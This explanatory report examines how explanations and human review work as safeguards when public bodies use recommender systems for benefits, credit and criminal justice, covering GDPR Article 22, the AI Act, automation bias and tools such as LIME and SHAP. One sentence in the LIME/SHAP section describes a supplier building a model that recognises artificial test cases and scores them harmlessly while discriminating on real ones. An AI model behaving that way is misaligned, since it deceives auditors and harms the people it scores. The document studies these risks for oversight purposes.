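# Explanation and human review as safeguards in government algorithmic decision systems

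## How public bodies use recommenders, and what explanation and review are meant to do

A recommender is software that scores, ranks or proposes an outcome for a case that a public official then decides. Some recommenders apply fixed rules, such as comparing the income on a benefit claim with the tax record. Others are statistical models that engineers fit to records of past cases, so that new cases score high if they resemble past problem cases. Either kind can be wrong, and a mistaken refusal or accusation of fraud can do a person lasting harm. Public bodies therefore tend to promise two safeguards: an explanation of what the system did, and a reviewing official who can accept or reject the recommendation.

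Welfare offices use recommenders to pick out claims that may contain errors or fraud. Child-protection agencies use them when deciding which reports of neglect or abuse to follow up. Employment services estimate how likely each jobseeker is to find work and use the estimates to allocate training and advisers' time. Judges in the United States consult risk scores when they decide whether to hold a defendant before trial. Immigration authorities sort visa applications into those that get a brief review and those that get a longer one. Other software suggests vacancies to jobseekers or towns where refugee families might settle. These suggestions don't involve suspicion of anyone, but a poor one can still have a large effect on a person's life.

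### The path of a case

An invented case shows the steps. A self-employed cleaner applies for housing benefit. The office's recommender takes data from her form, the tax register and the population register, and adds up points:

| What the recommender checks | Points |
|---|---|
| Stated income differs from the tax record by more than 10% | 30 |
| Applicant is self-employed | 20 |
| Applicant changed address in the past year | 15 |
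| A required document is missing | 10 |

Her stated income is 15% below the tax record, she is self-employed and she moved house in March, so she scores 30 + 20 + 15 = 65. The office flags any score of 50 or more. A flag is a recommendation to treat the case with suspicion or investigate it, and it sends her application to a reviewing official instead of the ordinary payment run. The official sees the flag and perhaps the points behind it, may ask her for bank statements, and then pays the claim, refuses it or passes it to an investigator.

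A manager chooses the threshold, often based on staffing. If the office receives 10,000 applications a year and can investigate 500, the manager will look for the score that about 500 applicants reach. Lowering the threshold to 40 would put more honest people under suspicion. If it were raised to 70, the cleaner would not be flagged, but neither would some applicants who are hiding income. An official who examines only flagged cases would never see those applications.

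Mistakes can also enter well before the official sees anything. The tax record may be two years old. The 20 points for self-employment may only reflect that earlier investigators looked hardest at self-employed people and so found most of the fraud there.

Real systems are usually less tidy. Estonia's unemployment insurance fund has used a recommender called OTT since 2020, and *Explaining It Your Way* (Weitz, Schlagowski and colleagues, 2024) describes its use. OTT uses 60 attributes of each unemployed person and five years of register data to predict the probability that the person will find a job within 180 days. The result appears in the case software that staff use every day. Employment consultants use it to distribute case managers' working time, and case managers use it in interviews to choose measures such as a language course or a driving licence. The same prediction informs decisions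 by two kinds of official, and neither decision is much like a grant or a refusal. This makes it harder to identify when somebody reviewed the recommendation.

### Kinds of explanation

A global explanation describes how the recommender behaves across all cases. For the housing-benefit office, it might be "self-employment adds 20 points to every application, and two-thirds of flagged applications come from self-employed people." A local explanation describes why the recommender gave its result in one case, such as "this application scored 65 because of an income mismatch, self-employment and a recent move." The reviewing official mostly needs local explanations. An auditor checking whether the system disadvantages one group needs a global explanation, because 20 points in a single file looks unremarkable.

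Feature attribution is a local explanation that gives each input a share of the score, here 30 for the mismatch, 20 for self-employment and 15 for the move. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gave the idea its standard form: the score was p because certain variables had certain values, and if those values had been different, with everything else constant, the score would have been p′. A counterfactual explanation for the cleaner would be "If your stated income had matched the tax record, you would have scored 35 and received no flag."

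Another counterfactual in her case is that she would have scored 45, also below the threshold, had she been an employee. Removing only the house move would leave her at exactly 50, so she would still be flagged. Both changes that would remove the flag alter a single input, but she can check and dispute the income figure, whereas nobody should advise her to give up her business to get housing benefit. Wachter and colleagues generally preferred small changes but accepted that several counterfactuals may help more than the nearest one, depending partly on what a person can change. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and get a different result next time. An explanation that helps someone get a different result next time can still be a weak ground for appeal.

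The points table is an interpretable model, a model simple enough that its own structure is the explanation. An official can rework the cleaner's score by hand. Guidance from the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, counts linear regression, rule lists and decision trees as broadly interpretable, but adds that a very deep tree or a very long list stops being readable.

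Suppose the office now replaces its table with a random forest, which combines the outputs of hundreds of decision trees (OTT is one of these). No official can read the forest directly, but analysts can still produce a post hoc explanation, meaning one computed afterwards, such as "the income mismatch contributed most to this score." Two common tools, LIME and SHAP, produce these feature attributions. LIME fits a simple model to the recommender's results for cases close to the one in question, and SHAP averages the effect of an input over many combinations of the others. The resulting shares are estimates, whereas those from the points table were plain arithmetic. The ICO warns that such tools often give imperfect approximations and can mislead people who rely on them too heavily.

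An explanation based on an approximation can even name an input that the model does not use. If nationality correlates with postcode in the office's data, a simplified copy of the forest could reproduce most of its flags using nationality, although the forest uses only postcode. Recommenders built on large language models add a further difficulty. As *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) points out, these models can write a plausible explanation that does not reflect what drove the output.

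Even a perfectly accurate explanation describes the recommender, not the applicant. Thirty points for an income mismatch mean only that two figures differ. The official still has to find out whether the cleaner concealed earnings, lost a client last winter, or had a figure mistyped by a clerk.

### When a person looks

The housing-benefit office can place human review at several points. It can set a checkpoint before the decision, where a case cannot proceed until a person has examined it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), treats review at this stage as potentially the most consequential, because the official can still intervene before the output takes effect.

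Review on request comes after the decision, when the cleaner receives a refusal and asks for a person to look again. It costs much less because many people never ask, but those people get no review. Michigan's unemployment agency showed the danger of relying on the affected person to respond. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) recounts how the agency's MIDAS system flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them no longer checked and, when no answer came, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong. Where a human reviewer had taken part, the figure was 44%, which is still a dreadful error rate. The two figures cover different sets of cases, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the reviewers.

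The office can also check a sample of its decisions. Each month, a supervisor might draw 200 decided applications, both flagged and unflagged, and have a colleague decide them again from scratch. This can reveal undeserved payments in unflagged applications and patterns across groups of applicants, though usually too late for many of the people affected.

Engineers use a parallel set of terms. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and examines overall performance. Approving each decision gives the strongest control but turns into rubber-stamping when cases come too fast. Monitoring depends on attention, which fades, and examining overall performance reveals harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining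 the three according to the stakes, roughly as an office does when it sends large or doubtful claims to a checkpoint and samples the rest.

An override is a decision by the reviewing official to depart from the recommendation. In the cleaner's case, the official overrides the flag by accepting her explanation and paying the claim. Overrides can be counted, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that an official who never overrides, or seems to do so at random, is not exercising meaningful oversight. But the count alone can mislead, because an official may override a correct flag, and a low rate could mean that the flags are accurate.

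Automation bias can undermine the review. It is the tendency to follow a system's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system does not flag. An official with this bias may refuse the cleaner even though her bank statements support her, or overlook a forged lease because no flag mentioned it. EDPS cites the police in Durham, England, who from 2017 used a tool called HART to sort suspects by risk of reoffending and frequently followed its recommendation. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of automation bias, because officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. Evidence of the bias has to come from cases in which the recommendation was wrong.

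Selective adherence means following a recommendation mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. An official who thinks self-employed people cheat will accept a flag on a self-employed cleaner in a minute, but spend half an hour looking for reasons to clear a retired teacher with the same score. Such an official may override recommendations quite often, and an office that monitored only the override rate would wrongly take this as a sign that human review was working.

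### What the safeguards are for

Crootof and colleagues observe that policymakers who require a human in the process rarely state what they want that person to do. They list nine possible roles, including preserving a job and serving as proof that something was done. When a public body makes decisions about individuals, the four most important purposes are catching errors, preventing discrimination, fitting the decision to the individual's circumstances, and keeping someone accountable.

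A check that catches errors can easily miss discrimination. Suppose the housing-benefit official compares every flagged income figure with recent payslips, which will catch stale tax records. Every self-employed applicant in the queue may still have a real mismatch, because their income varies, and the office would then question that group far more than employees who cheat in ways the recommender does not score. An official who sees one file at a time is unlikely to notice this pattern, so somebody has to look at the flags together.

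To fit a decision to the person, a reviewer needs to know what the recommender leaves out, but a list of attributions covers only the inputs it used. For example, COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American bail and parole decisions, does not account for the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, suggests that many may not know it is missing. Tailoring decisions can also make them less fair. As Crootof and colleagues note, an office that makes individual exceptions by default loses the fairness of treating like cases alike. A reviewer with wide discretion may therefore fit decisions to individuals but treat similar people unequally.

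Printing an official's name on every letter does little for answerability if the official could not have decided otherwise, even though it makes answerability look like the easiest of the four to achieve. In Poland, where employment offices used a profiling system between 2014 and 2019, advisers had the formal authority to change a jobseeker's category. EDPS reports that heavy workloads, poor training and unclear guidelines held them back, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for a result without having had real power over it. This may even leave the applicant worse off, with an official to complain about while the managers and suppliers behind the system stay out of view.

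### Three views of the safeguards

Opinion on whether explanation and human review can work as safeguards divides roughly three ways. The hopeful view is that human review is a workable safeguard when reviewers have good explanations. *AllotNet* (2026), which proposes a system for allocating humanitarian aid, lets the software queue cases for human review but not reject anyone, and gives the reviewer readable weights to help question why a case came out as it did. Its tests used an artificial population, so they cannot show how busy staff would use those weights, and the paper does not treat oversight as a guarantee.

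Others think the promise of human review gives a false sense of security. *Humanwashing* (2026) takes up the policy scholar Ben Green's objection that such promises assume, without examination, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) raises the same doubt about Avola, a benefits tool whose entry in a public register of algorithms assures readers that caseworkers have the final say. If caseworkers or their managers treat the output as neutral and objective, that final say may have very little effect, and the assurance hides this from applicants.

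A third group focuses first on the choice of model. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models simple enough to read, because any explanation of an unreadable model is bound to misdescribe it somewhere, and because simple models often predict about as well on the structured records that courts and agencies hold. The ICO partly agrees. It tells organisations that process social or demographic data to prioritise interpretable models, but allows opaque ones if the organisation has weighed the risks and can explain the results well enough. Rudin's argument does not settle the doubts about review, since a caseworker with many files to clear may not read even a short points table.

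## What the law requires, and the objection to relying on human review

Public bodies in the European Union must follow two sets of rules on human review. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions made by software alone. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems in sensitive fields, even where an official makes the final decision. Britain now permits most automated decisions if people can ask for human review afterwards, while Canada requires officials to make decisions with serious effects. Lawmakers in all these places have assumed that officials can oversee these systems effectively. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that the evidence mostly contradicts this assumption.

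### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This includes decisions based on profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict something about a person, such as income or reliability. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, cites the EU's Court of Justice in treating Article 22 as a general prohibition, although the wording suggests a right that somebody has to claim. It sets out this reading in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), its advice to the government on tax and benefits. On this reading, a public body can break the rule by setting up a prohibited process, even if nobody complains.

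*Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. Public bodies mostly need a law, since someone who depends on housing benefit can hardly refuse consent. That law must itself protect the people affected. Dutch legislation lets public bodies automate decisions that require little judgment, such as awarding child benefit, but not decisions based on profiling. It also leaves each body to devise its own safeguards. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers that provision invalid under EU law because each body would be writing the rules meant to bind it. General administrative law can often supply the missing safeguards through its duties to give reasons and hear objections.

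What the law requires depends heavily on what counts as the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to banks. After one bank refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score, the CJEU had to decide in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) whether SCHUFA had itself made an automated decision, although the bank made the final choice. The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) lists three conditions: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and its effects must be legal or significant. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that refusing credit was serious enough, so the remaining question was whether a score could be a decision.

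The court held that the credit score could itself count as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the main reason for the ruling, that counting only the bank's refusal would leave a gap in legal protection, because SCHUFA produced the score but the bank decided on the loan. As MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains, the German court still had to establish whether the score had determined the refusal, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA met the conditions for it.

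In a letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the Dutch senate, the government said that Article 22 can apply even when a person makes the final decision, if that decision depends mainly on the score. A housing-benefit office therefore can't avoid the article merely by having an official make the final decision.

The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, and frequent agreement is weak evidence of how officials review cases when the system's recommendations are usually right. If 97 of every 100 flags in the housing-benefit office are correct, officials who check every file properly will uphold about 97, while officials who approve every flag without checking will uphold 100. To show that people are deciding, the office would need evidence of what its officials examined and why they agreed.

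The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens looks mainly at effects to determine whether Article 22 applies. Any selection the software makes that has consequences for a person counts as a decision, and an office that flags 1% of applicants has also profiled the other 99%. But Article 22 applies only if the effects are legal or significant. Having to send in extra documents normally isn't significant, and neither is a higher chance that the office will find a mistake. An unannounced home visit based on the score alone could be significant, and so could a flag that is shared with other agencies or repeatedly leads to new investigations. The official has to intervene after the flag is raised and before it has effects of this kind.

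According to a minister's answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the Dutch lower house, the tax, benefits and customs agencies need no special law to select cases automatically if they meet certain conditions. They may use the selection only to decide whether to ask questions or gather information, and any consequences may follow only after meaningful human intervention. They must also meet other conditions, including having checked the selection for discrimination.

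### What makes intervention meaningful

European guidelines on Article 22 forbid organisations from "fabricating human involvement" and require oversight that is more than a token gesture, but they give little help in telling meaningful oversight from token oversight. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, went further in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft it put out for consultation that March.

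Under the draft, officials should be able to weigh everything relevant, including facts that the software never received. A recommender may flag an enormous sum that a person would recognise as a misplaced comma, or an empty address field when the applicant has a protected address. If officials cannot consider such facts, the decision may count as solely automated even though a person signed it.

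Officials also need a general understanding of how the recommender reaches its results. The 2024 advice is stricter and requires them to know how the automated process works and how it shapes the final decision. If one person can't master both the subject and the model, the authority suggests a team. The authority also wants officials to have the power to act in practice as well as formally. In one example, a manager gets an alert that an employee is underperforming and immediately sees that the alert concerns the wrong employee, but has never received instructions for making changes in the system.

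The authority published its final guidelines on 23 July 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) notes that they cover all sectors. They contain examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The guidelines set no passing standard, and the authority described its draft as a tool, explicitly not a checklist. Each office therefore still has to argue from its own circumstances that its review is real.

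### The AI Act

The AI Act divides duties between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the body that uses it. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

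Article 26 requires the user of a system, such as a benefit office, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The office must also follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system performs.

These duties do not yet bind a benefit office. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like the benefit office's and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, Article 22 of the GDPR is the main legal safeguard.

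The GDPR and the AI Act overlap only partly. A points table that staff wrote by hand probably falls outside the AI Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only executes rules written by people, but using the table can still lead to a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR. A random forest trained on past cases would come under both laws. Careful human review doesn't take a high-risk system out of the AI Act, so an office that has satisfied the GDPR may still have to train its staff and monitor the system.

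Scholars often describe human oversight as a way to protect autonomy. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, point out that Article 14's stated aim is instead to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They think the Act only partly supports fair decisions. Among other things, they criticise how it splits duties between supplier and user, and its lack of provisions on organisation-wide oversight or on how long oversight must last. They also worry that the explanations the Act relies on could make officials trust the system too much.

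### Britain, Canada and the United States

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in domestic law with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026. A decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Public bodies may now take most such decisions if they inform the person, let them comment on the decision and contest it, and arrange human intervention if asked.

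The old restriction now applies mainly to sensitive data. These articles would not stop a British housing office from automating the refusal of the self-employed cleaner from the earlier example. But if information about her health counted towards the result, the office would need her explicit consent or a legal basis tied to a substantial public interest. Ministers can refine the meaning of "meaningful" by regulation. The ICO had already warned in 2020, in guidance that Green quotes, that a decision remains within Article 22 even if somebody has "rubber-stamped" it.

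Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal agencies and covers software that decides alone or helps officials decide. An agency first completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels, from Level I for slight effects that are brief and reversible to Level IV for very serious, irreversible ones. Systems at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points in the process, and a person must make the final decision.

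In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for how US federal agencies use AI. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators and ensure suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give people timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in writing for particular systems.

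States have added their own rules. A 2020 Washington law allows agencies to base high-impact decisions on facial recognition only with "meaningful human review". A 2025 Montana law requires a person to review certain government AI decisions and recommendations. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, groups Montana with Maryland, Kentucky and Texas, where lawmakers have combined inventories of AI systems, impact assessments and review duties. He considers this real progress but fears that review will become "procedural theater" if nobody looks at how the software changes officials' behaviour.

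| Rules | Who must review | When | With what powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone able to judge whether the flag is right | Before legal or significant effects, unless an exception applies | Prevent or change those effects |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | Competent, trained people whom the user assigns | While the system is in use | Disregard or reverse an output, stop the system |
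| UK, Articles 22A–22D | A person with meaningful involvement | Usually on request, after the decision | Intervene in a decision that the person contests |
| Canada's directive | An official, at Levels III and IV | Before the final decision | Take the final decision |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Trained operators, and a human reviewer on appeal | During use, and after a negative decision where appropriate | Intervene, reconsider the result |

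### One check, two results

Suppose the housing-benefit office flags the cleaner because her score has passed 50. A trained official, who knows how the score works and is free to override it, spends forty minutes on her file, reads her bank statements, finds that she lost a client last winter and pays the claim in full. The decision on her benefit is therefore not solely automated, and the check would also meet Canada's requirement that a person make the final decision.

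But as soon as her score passed 50, the software also copied her name to a fraud list, which the council's debt collectors and the tax office can consult for five years, and nobody examined the entry before it took effect. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens takes the view that automatically storing or sharing the result of a risk selection for other purposes will quickly count as a significant effect, and that doing so requires specific legislation. The official's check is therefore adequate for the payment but not for the list entry. She stays on the list even if her claim is paid, unless the procedure includes a step to remove her. The office could avoid the problem by holding back the entry until the official has finished the check.

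### Why promises of review may do harm

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by what they require of the human official. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. For instance, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania answers concerns about its child-welfare score by pointing out that supervisors have full discretion over which calls to follow up. The remaining seven call for meaningful human input. None defines it precisely, but together they suggest that officials must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on its advice.

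He argues that all three approaches fail. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most of the systems that cause public anger, because courts and welfare agencies usually have a person in the process already. An agency can also avoid the restrictions by adding a nominal reviewer, though the SCHUFA judgment, issued after he wrote, makes this harder in the EU. A right to human review afterwards helps only people who know about it and can pursue it, and the harm may happen before the review does.

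Green concludes from experiments and field studies that people are poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad, which weakens the case for discretion, otherwise the more promising option. They follow wrong recommendations and reject right ones. Judges in several American jurisdictions, for example, often detained defendants who were recommended for release, and were harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same score.

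He argues that requiring human review to be "meaningful" doesn't fix its problems. Judges already have the power to disagree with an algorithm. In some experiments, explanations meant to help people understand outputs led them to trust wrong ones more. Training and explicit instructions to verify the output reduce automation bias but don't eliminate it.

These findings reflect a more general difficulty with expecting staff to catch the mistakes of an algorithm that their agency typically bought because it predicts better than they do. Judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one's own, especially when it is unclear how the prediction was made.

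Green therefore objects to a rule of thumb in European and British guidance that treats very frequent agreement with the algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing it. He thinks that if an algorithm is so unreliable that officials often need to override it, or if it ignores something essential to the decision, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Counting overrides would reassure the public without fixing either problem.

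Green also argues that human review gives false reassurance. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing, provided that they used their own discretion and received a list of warnings about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. By appealing to discretion, the court avoided deciding whether COMPAS was good enough and whether a score should influence punishment at all.

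Human review also shifts blame onto lower-ranking staff. Police in Detroit wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its operators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the suppliers had far more say than the detective in whether the city used it.

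Perfect reviewers would answer only part of the objection, because a surveillance system can be unjust even when it is accurate. Good error-checking might then make matters worse by giving critics fewer errors to cite.

### Justification, evidence and public approval

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm in a public written report before adopting it for high-stakes decisions. He doesn't want agencies to remove the reviewers and let algorithms run alone.

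The report must first justify using the algorithm. Some uses are off limits no matter how accurate the tool is, and he mentions facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates. For other uses, the algorithm's role depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. A trustworthy algorithm can mostly handle a decision that needs little judgement, and too much human involvement might even make the decision worse. If a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people alone should decide. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency should use the algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit.

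The agency must then present evidence that the review works. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the officials who would use the tool. After launch the agency should keep monitoring the review, for example by checking whether officials override recommendations differently for different racial groups. The housing-benefit office would have to show that officials who see the flags make better decisions than officials who don't, not just that most flags are correct.

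Finally, the public or an elected body must approve the report before the agency may use the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology. A department must publish a report on its plans, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's approval. Federal and state agencies could adapt their existing procedure for publishing draft regulations, taking comments and responding to them.

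Existing law covers only some of this. In 2022 Green knew of no policy that required agencies to test officials and the algorithm together before launch. M-25-21 now requires testing, though mainly of the AI system. The AI Act will require public bodies to describe their oversight measures in an impact assessment, but not to show that those measures work. Neither makes public approval a condition of using the system.

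### Replies to the objection

One reply is that human review doesn't have to work alone. Corrêa and colleagues accept that overseers may trust a system too much or lack the time or knowledge to challenge it, but still consider the extra safeguard preferable from a regulator's point of view. The AI Act also sets requirements for data quality, accuracy and documentation, alongside the human oversight required by Article 14. This reply is persuasive for an office that has tested its recommender thoroughly and treats any errors its officials catch as a bonus. It is much weaker for a court that admits a doubtful score because judges can ignore it. The reply also doesn't remove the risk that managers will test less thoroughly because they count on a reviewer to catch errors.

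Some field evidence is also more favourable to human review than the overall picture. Green himself cites an evaluation of the Allegheny child-welfare tool in which staff overrode many erroneous scores. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often when a person had taken part, although the groups of cases differed. Overrides are also hard to evaluate from outside. A judge who detains a defendant against the score may be prejudiced, or may have heard of a threat to a witness that the score did not take into account. A study that counts every departure from an accurate prediction as a mistake would misclassify the second judge's decision. The racial differences in judges' overrides are harder to explain this way.

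But if the official were removed, nobody would notice the misplaced comma or the protected address before the refusal went out. Corrêa and colleagues add that software can't be held liable, and that a person can respond to circumstances such as an illness or a crisis at home. Green agrees that some decisions need this kind of attention, but he would protect it by keeping algorithms out of many of them. However, unaided officials can be inconsistent and prejudiced, which is one reason agencies turned to algorithms.

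The disagreement is therefore largely about the burden of proof. Current law mostly lets an agency proceed once it has put a competent person in place, whereas Green would presume that review fails until the agency shows otherwise. A small municipality with a handful of caseworkers could hardly run an experiment convincing enough to meet his standard by itself. Public approval could also become another source of false comfort if councillors approved reports they didn't understand. Spatola would keep human review but have agencies test whether officials can still spot failures after long exposure to a system that is usually right.

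Green expects research to improve human oversight somewhat, but says that how much it could improve is an open empirical question. The strongest evidence against his pessimism would be a finding that officials in a working public body reject wrong recommendations much more often than correct ones, and make better decisions with the recommender than without it.

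## Using explanations before launch to find a recommender's risks

Before a recommender scores a live application, officials can examine what drives its scores overall, look for inputs that stand in for traits such as nationality, follow single test cases through the model, and compare its errors between groups of past applicants. Comparing errors requires finding out which flags were right, as well as access to the model. Amsterdam took these steps with Smart Check, a recommender for welfare applications that it designed to be readable, and still abandoned it after a live pilot in 2023.

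### A score that staff can add up

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine (EBM). Software builds such a model from a large number of small decision trees, each of which looks at one input or one pair of inputs. It then merges all the trees for an input into a single curve, which gives the contribution of every possible value of that input:

score = baseline + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + … + contributions of selected pairs

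The pairs allow for combinations. A large bank balance might mean little for an applicant of 66 and a lot for one of 19. Since the score can be any number, positive or negative, a last step turns it into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose the housing-benefit office replaces its points table with an EBM and flags anyone whose probability is above 0.56. The self-employed cleaner starts from a baseline of −1.5. Her income mismatch adds 0.9, her self-employment 0.6 and her recent house move 0.4. The sum is 0.4, which gives a probability of about 0.60, so the office flags her. Without the house move, the sum would be 0 and the probability 0.50, so the office would not flag her.

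A probability of 0.56 corresponds to a score of about 0.24, so removing either of the other two contributions would also clear her. An official who looked only at the largest contribution, the mismatch, would miss that the flag depends just as much on the move.

EBM software usually centres each curve so that the average contribution across the training cases is zero. Removing the 0.4 to get the result "without the house move" therefore gives the cleaner an average housing history rather than deleting the input. The 0.4 also isn't evidence that moving house makes anyone less honest.

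### Estimating contributions for an unreadable model

A random forest has no such sum to read. LIME and SHAP estimate one for a single case.

To explain the cleaner's flag, LIME generates a few thousand artificial applications by varying the details of hers, and has the forest score them. It then fits a simple linear formula to the scores, giving the most weight to the applications closest to hers. The terms of that formula are the contributions. The analyst has to choose what counts as close, and a different choice can change the contributions. Running LIME again can also change them, because the artificial applications are random.

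SHAP adds the cleaner's details one at a time and records how the average score changes. Each detail's effect depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. In a forest with an average score of 0.20, fixing only her income mismatch and filling in everything else from other people's files raises the average to 0.30. Fixing only her self-employment gives 0.25, and fixing both gives 0.60. The mismatch adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.35 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.225. Self-employment adds 0.05 or 0.30, which averages to 0.175. The two values add up to the whole rise of 0.40.

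The arithmetic is correct, but an official who subtracts 0.175 from 0.60 will conclude that the cleaner would have scored about 0.43 as an employee, when the forest would have given her 0.30. Nearly all of the rise came from the combination, which the two separate shares don't show.

Filling in details from other files can also produce unrealistic cases, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of pension contributions. The explanation then depends partly on how the forest scores cases unlike any in its training data. A dishonest supplier could even build a model that detects artificial cases and gives them harmless scores, but discriminates in real ones.

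### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who wants readable models for high-stakes decisions, would have the office avoid these estimates. If an explanation matched the forest in every case, the office could use it in place of the forest. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong about the forest in the other 10%, and the official doesn't know which cases those are.

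Her best-known evidence that readable models can predict as well as opaque ones comes from court data in Broward County, Florida. A short list of rules predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that can use more than 130 items. Typing errors are also more likely with long questionnaires, and they are hard to notice when the formula is secret.

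She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs as well. A weaker version would require anyone offering an opaque model to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Even the weaker rule would help a benefit office, which rarely has the staff to build a readable model for comparison.

One objection to readable models is that a list of rules can't do much with a sound recording, and public bodies also use software to transcribe interviews with benefit applicants or identify an asylum seeker's dialect. Agencies sometimes add that applicants will game a model they can read. Rudin answers that a system open to gaming was probably badly designed. That is easier to accept for a credit score than for a welfare eligibility check, where an applicant can leave out a savings account.

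An office can test a model without being able to read it. Rotterdam's welfare fraud model used 500 decision trees and 315 inputs, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model file and the training data. Its reporters made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored every person twice. Any difference between a person's two scores came from the sex entry alone. They repeated the test for the other inputs and found that being young, being a parent and speaking poor Dutch were among the traits that raised the score.

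This test gives good evidence of what drives a model without relying on an approximation. But obtaining the material took nearly two years, and nobody outside the city could have run the test without it. Rotterdam's own code included a script to check whether some groups were over-represented among the highest scores, but the city confirmed that it had never run the script.

### Inputs that stand in for something else

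Removing nationality from a model achieves little if other inputs, called proxies, carry the same information. In Rotterdam, the language variables were the strongest proxies for ethnicity that the reporters could identify. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination by origin to select people as high risk based on language.

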